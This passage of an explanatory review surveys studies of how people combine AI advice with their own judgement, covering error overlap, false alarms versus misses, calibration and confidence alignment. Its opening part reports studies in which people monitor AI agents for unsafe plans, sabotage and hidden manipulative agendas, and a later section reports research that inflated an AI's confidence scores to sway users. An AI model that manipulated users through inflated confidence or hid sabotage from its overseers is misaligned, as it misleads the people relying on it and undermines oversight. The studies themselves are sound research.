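The details suggest why. The interface showed the three candidates in random order and didn't reveal which one Sonnet favoured, so people couldn't simply defer to its first choice. Yet when Sonnet's favourite was wrong and another candidate was right, people who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception by AI models and 16% of the time on questions about people's preferences between responses. Presumably Sonnet's wrong favourite was often the most plausible of the three. With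 the other method, Gemini left people little to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, it filled in 96% of the smaller answers itself.

The kind of mistake also matters when someone is overseeing an AI system. In one task, people judged whether an AI agent's plan was safe. They recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans on their own, 81.2% with the three candidates, and 84.9% with the divided questions. They did better on safe plans with this help, but that matters little if the check is meant to catch unsafe ones.

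The help may not have caused the whole drop, because Shi and colleagues collected the answers in separate online studies and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random. On two of the eight data sets, the models that helped people couldn't search the web but the comparison models could, so some of the advice was probably worse than the comparison suggests.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier project by many of the same researchers, found a milder version of this pattern. The researchers tested people and GPT-5-mini on 1,886 questions about knowledge, factual accuracy, long texts and deception. They then picked out questions on which the model was unsure and showed people its two most likely answers. People's accuracy on these questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. They gained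 17.4 percentage points where the model's own answer was right, but only 5.3 where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could have been chance. The help didn't measurably reduce how often people corrected the model's mistakes, but it added few new corrections.

Xu and colleagues also found that, in conversations where an AI assistant might have a hidden agenda, people were better at detecting social manipulation and the model was better at detecting technical threats. In records of AI agents at work, people caught red flags familiar from everyday fraud, while the model caught sabotage buried in routine operations. Their mistakes differed for understandable reasons, so in principle each could have corrected the other's. But people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so people had little chance to correct the model.

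### Combining independent answers

Advice asks a person to judge two things at once, the case itself and whether the model is more likely to be right about it than she is. An alternative is to keep the answers independent and let a rule combine them. Berger and colleagues studied a simple rule of this kind, which they call the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and a model judge the case separately.
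2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing the model's answer, and that judgement decides.

Berger and colleagues applied this rule to the 10 data sets by pairing people who had judged the same cases without AI. The rule was more accurate than giving people advice in all 10, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, with a pooled difference of 4.45 points. When the model also explained its answers, the rule still did better in 11 of 16 comparisons and clearly worse in three. All three involved fake hotel reviews, which people can barely tell from real ones, so the second person did little better than chance.

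The second person can be described by the same two rates as someone who takes advice. When the model was right and the first person wrong, the second person sided with the model 71% of the time. When the model was wrong and the first person right, the second person still sided with the model 53% of the time. Applied to the doctor's two models, the measured rates give these scores:

| How disagreements end | Sides with the model when it is right | Sides with the model when it is wrong | Score with A | Score with B |
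|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor weighs the advice | 34% | 20% | 73 | 76 |
| A second doctor decides independently | 71% | 53% | 77 | 81 |

Independent judgement raises the score with either model, and with model B the team scores just above the 80 that the model would get alone. But model B's lead over model A grows only from about three points to four. The second doctor does better mainly because she sides with the model more often, and the model is right in most disagreements. She is not much better than the first doctor at telling when it is right.

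Across the 10 data sets, the model disagreed with people and was right in 21% of all cases, and it disagreed and was wrong in 13%. Always following the model would therefore have gained about eight percentage points over people alone. The second person's rates also produce a gain of about eight points. On average, the rule wasted less than advice did, but it seems to have done only about as well as the model by itself.

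The rule also uses more human labour, because each disagreement between the first person and the model needs another judgement. They disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the data set. Berger and colleagues compared one person with advice against a procedure that often uses two people, so part of the gain may come from the extra person rather than from independence. When the extra person was a poor performer, the rule was one to three points less accurate than advice. Berger and colleagues suggest keeping senior specialists for the disagreements, where their time is most valuable.

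Combining answers may work better for open questions, such as what disease a patient has. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research in which Nikolas Zöller and colleagues used more than 40,000 diagnoses to simulate groups of doctors and AI models. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, and adding a single model to a group of doctors improved accuracy substantially. When many diagnoses are possible, wrong answers will often differ from each other, while right answers will match. A method that looks for agreement can use this difference, but not when there are only two possible answers, because wrong answers then match too. The diagnoses were based on written case summaries, though, and none of the groups treated a patient.

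Other ways of combining independent answers have done less well. Shi and colleagues tested rules for choosing between the person's answer and the model's, across 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure and pairing. Even the best rule for each combination did on average 0.3 points worse than using only the more accurate party. Xu and colleagues raised accuracy from 68.9% with the model alone to 69.3%, but their study was too small to distinguish that gain from chance. Choosing the correct answer whenever either party had it would have gained nearly nine points. These results are consistent with those of Berger and colleagues, whose rule clearly beat advice but did not, on average, beat the model.

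Conversation is another alternative to fixed advice and may preserve more of what people know. Riedl and Weidmann analysed data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. They estimate that chatting with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points, and chatting with Llama raised it by 16. People improved even on questions that the model couldn't answer by itself, where fixed advice had made people worse. This may be because a person in a chat can ask about one step of a problem or notice a contradiction. The two models were 32 points apart in accuracy, so the data can't show whether a model is more valuable in conversation when its mistakes differ from the person's.

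## Does it matter whether the mistakes are false alarms or misses?

Equally accurate models can get different cases wrong and make different kinds of mistakes. A model that checks X-rays for pneumonia can raise a false alarm about healthy lungs or miss pneumonia. Its true positive rate is the share of X-rays with pneumonia that it flags, and its true negative rate is the share of X-rays without pneumonia that it clears.

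Accuracy is a weighted average of these two rates. If p is the share of X-rays that show pneumonia, then:

accuracy = p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × true negative rate

A model with a lower true positive rate than another can therefore match its accuracy with a higher true negative rate. If half of the doctor's 100 X-rays show pneumonia, a model that misses 18 cases and raises 2 false alarms is as accurate as one that misses 2 and raises 18. Developers can shift the balance between misses and false alarms by changing how confident a model must be before it raises an alarm.

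### Three assistants with the same accuracy

*Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen et al., 2022) tested whether this balance affects joint decisions. The participants were 58 volunteers recruited from Stall Catchers, an online game in which the public helps Alzheimer's research. Players watch short videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing or has stalled.

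Each volunteer worked with one of three simulated assistants. In every set of 40 videos, 20 vessels were stalled and 20 were flowing, and all three assistants were right about 30 of them:

| Assistant | Stalls detected | Stalls missed | Flowing vessels recognised | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 15 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 75% |
| Miss-prone | 11 | 9 | 19 | 1 | 75% |
| False-alarm-prone | 19 | 1 | 11 | 9 | 75% |

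After some practice, the volunteers judged 40 videos alone. They then judged 40 with the assistant while learning the correct answers, and a final 40 with the assistant but without the answers. When they had the assistant, they saw its recommendation before giving any answer.

Volunteers' average accuracy rose from 66% alone to 73% with an assistant. They averaged 72% with the balanced assistant, 72% with the miss-prone one and 77% with the false-alarm-prone one, but the three groups did not differ significantly (p = .55). This is weak evidence that the assistants were equally useful, because an experiment of this size would detect a difference as large as the observed one only about 15% of the time (power = .15).

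Inkpen and colleagues then divided the volunteers by how accurate they had been alone. The 16 weakest improved with every assistant, while the accuracy of the nine strongest, who were already right 88% of the time, did not change. Among the 33 in the middle, accuracy rose from 70% to 80% with the false-alarm-prone assistant, but only from 66% to 70% with the balanced one and from 68% to 72% with the miss-prone one. Six of the eight volunteers in this middle group who used the false-alarm-prone assistant finished above 75%, beating both their own earlier scores and the assistant's.

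Eight people is a very small sample, though, and the researchers formed these groups after seeing the scores. The three groups of middling volunteers differed significantly in accuracy (p = .043), but that test combined the rounds with and without an assistant. It did not test whether one group gained more than the others, and the group with the false-alarm-prone assistant had started slightly ahead.

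The pattern plausibly arose because the false-alarm-prone assistant compensated for the volunteers' weakness. On their own, the volunteers recognised 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalled ones. This assistant was good at recognising stalled vessels, and it mostly erred by calling a flowing vessel stalled, a mistake the volunteers were well placed to catch. They rejected about 68% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 48% of the miss-prone assistant's, and followed correct recommendations from both assistants about 80% of the time.

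Lower error overlap would explain only a little of the six-point difference in gains among the middling volunteers. Suppose that, within each kind of vessel, the volunteers' mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's. The volunteers and the false-alarm-prone assistant would then both be wrong on about 7% of videos, compared with 10% for the miss-prone assistant. If the volunteers accepted opposing advice at the rates in Berger and colleagues' data, that lower overlap would add about half a percentage point to their gain. It would add less than four points even for someone who always knew which advice to accept. The six-point difference must have come mostly from how the volunteers handled each kind of mistake, or from chance.

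### When one kind of mistake costs more

Team accuracy counts a missed stall and a false alarm as equally bad, but in many decisions one is much worse than the other. A missed pneumonia can kill a patient, while a false alarm may lead only to another test.

Suppose a false alarm does one unit of harm and a miss does five. Over 40 videos, the balanced assistant's mistakes would do 30 units of harm, the miss-prone assistant's 46 and the false-alarm-prone assistant's 14. Someone who called every vessel stalled would make 20 false alarms and no misses, doing 20 units of harm. A person with no evidence of her own should therefore follow only the false-alarm-prone assistant. The other two would be no use to her, even though they are right 75% of the time.

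The volunteers did have evidence of their own, and the study reports how often they recognised each kind of vessel with and without help. Those rates give the cost of their decisions:

| Assistant | Cost of the assistant's own mistakes | Cost of volunteers' mistakes alone | Cost of volunteers' mistakes with the assistant | Value of assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 30 | 48 | 38 | 10 |
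| Miss-prone | 46 | 49 | 43 | 6 |
| False-alarm-prone | 14 | 46 | 32 | 14 |

The false-alarm-prone assistant was worth more than twice as much as the miss-prone one, measured in costs avoided. If instead a false alarm cost five times as much as a miss, the miss-prone assistant would be worth the most, at about 10 units, compared with 7 for the false-alarm-prone assistant and 6 for the balanced one.

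These sums are rough because the volunteers were not trying to avoid either kind of mistake in particular. If they had known that misses were the more serious mistake, they would probably have reported more stalls with any assistant. But the direction of the effect has better support than the result for middling volunteers. In all three groups, people improved significantly only on the kind of vessel that their assistant recognised more often than they did. Those with the miss-prone assistant became better at recognising flowing vessels, and those with the other two became better at detecting stalls.

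How bad a false alarm is compared with a miss depends on the task and on what happens after an alarm. Kay, Patel and Kientz (2015), in *How Good is 85%?*, designed a survey to measure how prospective users weigh the two mistakes. One of their examples is a home alarm that detects strangers and either texts the owner or calls the police. The detector could be the same in both versions, but a false alarm is a much bigger nuisance when it brings the police.

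People may also prefer mistakes that are easier to correct. In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) gave 325 people one of two versions of an email assistant that highlights meeting requests. Both versions were right about 10 of 20 emails. One missed two requests and wrongly highlighted eight other emails, while the other missed eight and wrongly highlighted two.

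The researchers expected people to prefer the version with few false alarms, the common view among practitioners. Instead, people thought the version with few misses was more accurate (71% versus 58%) and were more willing to accept it. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest this is because a reader can ignore a wrong highlight, but after a miss has to read more carefully and schedule the meeting by hand. These results concern only people's opinions.

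### When one kind of case is more common

The email experiment also has a flaw, because the two versions were tested on inboxes with different numbers of real meeting requests. Each version correctly highlighted five requests, but one missed two and the other missed eight, so their 20-email inboxes contained 7 and 13 real requests. People using the version with many misses had eight meetings to schedule by hand instead of two, partly because their inbox contained more meetings. They may have disliked the extra work as much as the kind of mistake.

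The mix of cases matters in the blood-vessel study too, for a different reason. Its three assistants are equally accurate only because half of the vessels were stalled. In the ordinary Stall Catchers game, players see flowing vessels four times as often as stalled ones. If the assistants detected each kind of vessel at the same rates there, their accuracies would be:

| Assistant | Accuracy when half of vessels are stalled | Accuracy when a fifth of vessels are stalled |
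|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 75% | 75% |
| Miss-prone | 75% | 87% |
| False-alarm-prone | 75% | 63% |

This follows from the formula for accuracy. As p changes, each model's accuracy moves along a straight line between its true negative rate and its true positive rate. Two different lines can cross only once, so two models that balance their mistakes differently can match at no more than one mix of cases. An experimenter who matches them on a test set with equal numbers of each kind, as is common, has not matched them for a clinic where one patient in ten is ill. (Matching can fail in other ways as well.)

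A person in the loop may reduce the effect. If the volunteers also kept recognising each kind of vessel at the same rates, their team accuracy in the ordinary game would be about 79% with either the miss-prone or the false-alarm-prone assistant, even though the assistants' own accuracy would differ by 24 points. Volunteers with the miss-prone assistant would gain more, about eight points rather than six, because they would start lower. But the assumption that their recognition rates would stay the same is doubtful, because people who know that stalls are rare tend to report fewer of them.

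### Alarms of equal reliability

Engineers had to choose between more false alarms and more misses long before AI assistants existed, because every alarm needs a threshold. After Sorkin and Woods's theoretical work on alarm settings, other researchers ran experiments with equally reliable alarms, some prone to false alarms and others to misses.

One of the clearest studies is *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), in which 32 students did two tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place, and they watched a hard-to-read gauge and pressed a key if its value left a safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. Some students had no aid, some had a perfect alarm, and some had one of two alarms that were each right on 48 trials (60%).

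The false-alarm-prone version caught all 40 failures but sounded on 32 of the 40 normal trials. The miss-prone version gave no false alarms but caught only eight failures. So the first version was always right when it was silent, and the second was always right when it sounded. The first version's alarms and the second's silences were each right only 56% of the time. The researchers told the students which kind of mistake to expect.

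| Aid | Detection score | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect alarm | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
| Miss-prone alarm | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |
| False-alarm-prone alarm | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |

The detection score measures how well people told failures from normal trials, with zero meaning they were guessing. Students did significantly worse with the false-alarm-prone alarm than with the miss-prone one. The rates at which they agreed with each alarm imply they were right on about 82% of trials with the false-alarm-prone alarm and 89% with the miss-prone one.

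Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on when it is silent. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance and misses should reduce only reliance. Misses did affect only reliance. But students whose alarm was prone to false alarms also kept checking the gauge when it was silent, even though it never missed a failure, and their joystick control suffered. They still treated about a third of the false alarms as real. Students with the miss-prone alarm overlooked only 5% of the failures it missed, presumably because they watched the gauge themselves.

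This result may not carry over to better models. Both faulty alarms were so unreliable that students using them detected failures less well, on average, than students with no aid. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier research suggesting that an aid can be worse than no aid when its reliability is below about 70% to 75%. Each group also had only eight students, and they had to divide their attention between two tasks, unlike a doctor who can study one X-ray at a time.

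False alarms may do more damage simply because an alarm that sounds in error is easier to notice than one that fails to sound. Yet Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, cite evidence that people made less use of false-alarm-prone aids even when the two kinds of mistake looked alike. They tried to reproduce this with simulated baggage X-rays and found no general difference between the two kinds of mistake in accuracy or response times, although people with a miss-prone aid responded faster when a target was present.

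Other evidence is also mixed. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, cites Rice and McCarley, among others, for the finding that false alarms often harm people's performance and trust more than misses do. But she points out that most of these studies used difficult detection tasks, and that one comparison of easy misses with easy false alarms found similar effects on trust. In driving, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* lists some simulator studies in which frequent false alarms made drivers less likely to heed warnings, and others in which compliance hardly changed. These experiments don't support a general rule that developers should prefer misses to false alarms, or the reverse.

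Two models can match on both kinds of mistake and still differ in value. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested this with professional airport screeners and analysed data from 99 of them. The screeners searched X-ray images of cabin bags for bombs, guns and knives, while a simulated bomb detector drew a red frame around anything suspicious. Each of the detector's three versions caught 75% of bombs, raised false alarms on 7% of bags without bombs and was 91% accurate overall.

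The versions differed only in where the 32 false alarms fell. In one version they all fell on harmless bags, in another they all fell on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image, and in the third they were split evenly between the two. Screeners' detection rate for knives was about eight percentage points lower when some or all of the false alarms fell on bags with weapons. They may have stopped searching once they had dealt with the red frame. Their detection of bombs did not differ significantly between versions, and neither did their trust in the detector, so asking screeners how much they trusted it would not have revealed the problem.

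Huegli and colleagues recommend automatically sending every bag with an alarm for a further search. Under that policy, a false bomb alarm on a bag with a knife would help, because the search could find the knife, whereas the same mistake is harmful when it steers a person's attention.

### When one model is better for everyone

Which of the three blood-vessel assistants is best depends on the costs and on the mix of cases. But one source of information can be at least as useful as another to every decision-maker, whatever the costs and mix of cases. The statistician David Blackwell showed in the early 1950s that this is true if and only if someone could imitate the second source by randomly altering the first one's answers without looking at the case. Random changes can't add information, so anyone with the first source can decide at least as well as they could with the second.

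Changing one assistant's answers at random cannot reproduce the other's error rates. Raising the miss-prone assistant's detection rate from 55% to 75% of stalls would mean changing 44% of its "flowing" answers to "stalled". Because these random changes would also affect flowing vessels, its false alarm rate would rise from 5% to 47%, far above the balanced assistant's 25%. Cutting the balanced assistant's false alarm rate from 25% to 5% would mean changing 80% of its "stalled" answers to "flowing", and it would then detect only 15% of stalls.

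So neither assistant is better for everyone. The same is true of any two yes-or-no models that beat chance and are equally accurate when half of the cases are positive, but make different proportions of false alarms and misses. Each model is more valuable than the other for some combination of how bad each kind of mistake is and how common positive cases are.

Comparing error rates in this way is enough only for someone with no other information about the case. The doctor has her own reading of the X-ray, so a model that detects more pneumonia and raises fewer false alarms than another could still help her less if it tends to be right only where she already is. She can be sure that it would help her at least as much as the other model only if Blackwell's condition holds within each group of X-rays that look the same to her.

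In 1987, the meteorologists Allan Murphy and Martin Ehrendorfer showed that equally accurate weather forecasts can differ in value to someone choosing between paying for protection and risking a larger loss, such as a fruit grower deciding whether to protect an orchard from frost. They also showed that a more accurate forecast can be worth less to that person than a less accurate one.

The same reversal can happen with the blood-vessel assistants. Suppose that flowing vessels are four times as common as stalled ones, and that a false alarm does one unit of harm and a miss does five. Per 100 vessels, the false-alarm-prone assistant would make 1 miss and 36 false alarms, for 41 units of harm. The miss-prone assistant would make 9 misses and 4 false alarms, for 49 units. A person who always followed the assistant's advice would therefore do less harm with the 63% accurate assistant than with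 the 87% accurate one. Following the more accurate assistant would be less harmful only if a miss did less than four times as much harm as a false alarm.

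## Can confidence scores and explanations separate two equally accurate models?

The blood-vessel assistants gave only recommendations. Many models also attach a confidence score to each answer, and some explain their answers. Two models can therefore give the same answer in every case, including the same mistakes, and still differ in how well they help a doctor decide when to follow them.

### Calibration and discrimination

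A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the diagnoses it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence scores separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones, and a model can be perfectly calibrated without discriminating at all.

Suppose models C and D are both calibrated and each diagnose 80 of 100 X-rays correctly. Model C reports 80% confidence every time. Model D reports 95% confidence on 60 X-rays, of which it gets 57 right, and 57.5% on the other 40, of which it gets 23 right. The doctor is right 70% of the time on every kind of X-ray. With model C, her best strategy is to always follow it, for a score of 80. With model D, she can follow the model on the 60 X-rays where it is confident and diagnose the other 40 herself. She then gets 57 of the 60 and 28 of the 40 right, for a score of 85.

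Model D's confidence scores help the doctor because they are high for 57 of its 80 right answers but only 3 of its 20 wrong ones. If she follows only high-confidence advice when the model disagrees with her, she accepts 71% of the right advice and 15% of the wrong advice. Model C's scores are all the same, so she can't use them to tell right advice from wrong.

How much model D's scores are worth depends on how accurate she is alone:

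| Doctor alone | Best score with model C | Best score with model D |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 80 |
| 60 | 80 | 81 |
| 70 | 80 | 85 |
| 80 | 80 | 89 |
| 90 | 90 | 93 |
| 95 | 95 | 95 |

Confidence scores help a decision-maker most when she and the model are equally accurate. If one is much more accurate than the other, she should go with the more accurate one's judgment, whatever the model's confidence score.

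The example also assumes that she is at least as accurate on the X-rays that model D is unsure about as on the others. Suppose instead that she is right on 80% of the 60 X-rays where model D is confident and 55% of the other 40. Her overall accuracy is still 70%, but she should follow model D on every X-ray, so its confidence scores don't help her. This could easily happen, because blurry or unusual X-rays are hard for both doctors and models.

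Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. If model D reported 99% and 75% instead of 95% and 57.5%, a doctor who took these figures at face value would always follow it and score only 80. She could score 85 again once she learned what the figures meant, or if a developer rescaled them. Rescaling couldn't help with model C, whose scores don't distinguish one X-ray from another. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity Improves AI-assisted Decision Making*, point out that better discrimination typically requires changes to a model's design or training.

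### Varying discrimination at fixed accuracy

Li and Steyvers call discrimination metacognitive sensitivity. They measure it by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC is 0.5 if the scores carry no information and 1 if they separate right from wrong answers perfectly. Model C's AUC is 0.5, and model D's is about 0.78 if ties count as half.

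They also worked out how accurate an ideal decision-maker would be with a given model. In their simplest version, the person is right with the same probability h on every case, and the model's accuracy is m. The model's scores follow two bell curves of equal width (on a suitable scale), one for right answers and one for wrong answers. If d is the distance between the curves' centres, measured in standard deviations, the AUC is Φ(d/√2). The person follows the model when its confidence is above the point where both are equally likely to be right. Team accuracy is then:

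h × [mΦ(r) + (1 − m)Φ(r + d)] + m × [1 − Φ(r)]

where r = [logit(h) − logit(m)]/d − d/2, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Here Φ(r) is the share of the model's right answers that fall below the switching point, and Φ(r + d) is the share of its wrong answers that do. The first part of the formula therefore covers cases where the person keeps her own answer, and the second part covers right answers that she takes from the model.

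Li and Steyvers ran an experiment with 110 participants to see whether real people benefit. Each participant watched 100 three-second animations of coloured dots. For each one, they chose the most common of four colours and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI assistant's answer and confidence, and could revise their own. They learned the correct answer before the next animation. Four of the five assistants were right 66% of the time and differed only in discrimination. The last column below gives the formula's result for each group's accuracy before advice.

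| Assistant's accuracy | Assistant's AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula for ideal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

This is one of the clearest matched-accuracy results. People did 11 percentage points better with the most discriminating assistant than with an equally accurate one whose scores carried no information. They even did better with the 55% accurate assistant than with three that were right 66% of the time. They also came within a few points of ideal use, so they clearly understood the scores well enough to act on them. (They could beat the formula slightly because it ignores that people know which of their own answers are shaky.)

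However, with an AUC of 0.99, the scores alone were almost enough to decide which answers to accept, and participants got feedback after every animation. The formula also assumes that people are just as accurate on the cases where the model is unsure. *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) tested the theory on real images by pairing people's answers with those of 20 image classifiers. Better discrimination still raised the pairs' accuracy, after allowing for how accurate the person and the classifier were alone, but the effect was only about half of what the theory predicted (0.07 compared with 0.15 in the paper's regressions). One likely reason is that classifiers and people are often unsure of the same images. A statistical rule chose between the two answers, so the test doesn't show what people would do with the scores.

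### Overconfident and underconfident models

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, held an AI's accuracy fixed and varied its calibration. They asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, a task people usually get right about 65% of the time. Each participant answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and confidence score. The AI was right on 70% of photos in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

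| AI's average confidence | Gain in accuracy | Gain when told about the AI's calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

People lost about 40% of the benefit when the AI's confidence was miscalibrated by only 10 points. With the underconfident AI, they passed up right answers more often. With the overconfident AI, they switched to wrong answers more often than with the calibrated one (41% compared with 28%), but not to right ones. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one identified the miscalibration, and most of the others thought the AI's confidence was about right.

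The last column comes from a second experiment with another 126 people. The researchers told them whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and gave them feedback during ten practice photos. About three-quarters then recognised a miscalibrated AI, but their decisions hardly improved. They stopped trusting its answers as well as its scores, although its answers were as accurate as before. People with the overconfident AI accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. Warning people about miscalibrated confidence scores therefore seems to help them much less than giving them calibrated scores.

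Li, Yang and colleagues set only the average confidence, and let the score for each photo vary by up to 15 points around it. This limits how precisely the experiment tests calibration, because an AI whose average confidence matches its accuracy can still be overconfident on some photos and underconfident on others.

Two years earlier, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou had found in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) that overconfident AI advice can help. Participants identified the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in online comments or a person's income bracket. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker. The "AI" advice was the average answer of an earlier group of people, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

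Participants left their answers unchanged about half the time, so the researchers looked for a way to make the advice more persuasive. They trained a small neural network on thousands of responses to predict how people react to advice, then used it to find a distortion of the confidence scores that would lead to the best final answers. The distortion raised the scores, including the weakest ones, but never changed which answer the advice recommended. In a new experiment with about 50 people per task, those who saw the inflated scores improved more on nearly every task. When the researchers repeated two of the tasks with people in Britain, final accuracy was 5.2 points higher with the inflated scores than with the original ones (8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities).

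These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the AI was much more accurate than people in one study and only slightly more accurate in the other. Suppose inflated confidence makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept advice that contradicts them, whether it is right or wrong. Their accuracy then rises by a tenth of the gap between the model's accuracy and their own. For paintings, where the advice was right 90% of the time and people 64%, this adds 2.6 points. For the three-city task, where the AI was right 70% of the time and people 65%, it adds only half a point, so becoming even slightly worse at telling right advice from wrong outweighs the gain. Vodrahalli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where inflating confidence scores added 3.1 points with advice that was 85% accurate but only 0.7 with advice that was 75% accurate.

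Inflated confidence therefore works mainly by pushing people towards automation. It helps when people trust a good model too little, but it removes information they need to catch the model's mistakes. It may also stop working once discovered, since people in the three-city study lost trust in the AI's answers when they learned that its scores were inflated. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and say it isn't ready for practical use. They didn't test experts or follow people over time.

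### Alignment with the person's own confidence

A model can be calibrated on average and still be confusing to someone who has an opinion of her own. Suppose the doctor leans for or against pneumonia on each of 80 X-rays, and a model reports either a 40% or a 60% chance of it. The table shows how many X-rays in each group actually show pneumonia:

| | Doctor leans against pneumonia | Doctor leans towards pneumonia |
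|---|---|---|
| Model reports 40% | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Model reports 60% | 15 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

The model is perfectly calibrated, since pneumonia appears in 16 of the 40 X-rays in the first row and 24 of the 40 in the second. The doctor's opinion is informative too. But pneumonia is less common when her opinion and the model's score both point to it than when only one does, perhaps because old scars on the lungs can make both wrong. To get the most diagnoses right, 58 of the 80, the doctor would have to diagnose pneumonia only when she and the model disagree.

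No sensible doctor would follow this rule, because when she leaned towards pneumonia, she would diagnose it if the model gave a probability of 40% but not if it gave 60%. A rule that never treats greater confidence in pneumonia as a reason to doubt it can get at most 56 right, by diagnosing pneumonia whenever the doctor leans towards it or the model puts its probability above 50%.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that this problem can arise even if the model reports the true probability given everything it has access to, because the person may know something else. They therefore proposed a further condition, alignment. A model's confidence is perfectly aligned with a person's if the event never becomes less likely when either one's confidence rises or both do. In symbols, let P(h, b) be the chance of pneumonia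 when the doctor's confidence is h and the model's is b. Alignment requires that

P(h, b) ≤ P(h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′.

The table violates this condition because, when the doctor leans towards pneumonia, P falls from 70% to 45% as the model's figure rises from 40% to 60%. If the condition holds, some sensible rule makes the best possible use of the two confidence levels. If it holds only approximately, the loss is at most proportional to the size of the violation.

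One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the model separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the model would report 10% or 75% when the doctor leans against pneumonia, and 70% or 45% when she leans towards it. She could then get 58 right by diagnosing pneumonia whenever the figure was above 50%. But the system would have to know her opinion before showing her a figure.

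Unlike accuracy, calibration and discrimination, alignment depends on the person as well as the model. The same model could be well aligned with one doctor and badly aligned with another who notices different things.

### The card game

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested alignment in an online card game with 703 participants. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. They then saw the AI's estimate of the chance that the card was red and could change their guess.

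Three groups of about 100 people had the same perfectly calibrated AI. For each of its estimates, half of the piles had more red cards than the estimate implied, and half had fewer. The researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards people saw:

- In the low-alignment group, the cards pointed the wrong way. People saw too few red cards when the pile had more than the AI estimated, and too many when it had fewer.
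- In another group, the cards exaggerated the difference between the pile and the AI's estimate.
- In the third group, the cards were a fair sample.

The largest violation of alignment was 0.20 in the low-alignment group, 0.10 in the group whose cards exaggerated the difference, and 0.06 in the group whose cards were a fair sample. When people's first guess was not the more common colour in the pile, the two better-aligned groups switched to that colour at least 15 percentage points more often than the low-alignment group.

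This evidence for alignment is weaker than it looks because the researchers changed what people knew rather than what the AI told them. People who saw a fair sample also had fewer rounds with misleading cards. The researchers tried to account for this by analyzing rounds with good and bad first guesses separately, but bad guesses arose in different circumstances in each group. Suppose 40% of a pile is red. In the group with exaggerated differences, people see too many red cards only if the AI's estimate is below 40%, so the AI correctly and firmly points to black. In the low-alignment group, they see too many only if the estimate is above 40%, so the AI points to black weakly or even points to red. People may therefore have corrected more mistakes simply because the AI gave them better help on those rounds.

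The theory explains little of the difference. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated how well people could have done with the best sensible rule, and the groups barely differed on this measure. They differed more in their actual decisions. One possible reason is that a good rule is easier to find when confidence is aligned. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez show that, with perfect alignment, a person needs only one cut-off for the AI's confidence at each level of her own confidence. In the card game, with four levels of human confidence and 12 possible AI estimates, she would have to learn four cut-offs rather than the right decision for each of 48 combinations. They tested this by running learning algorithms on data from earlier experiments, so we don't yet know whether people learn faster too.

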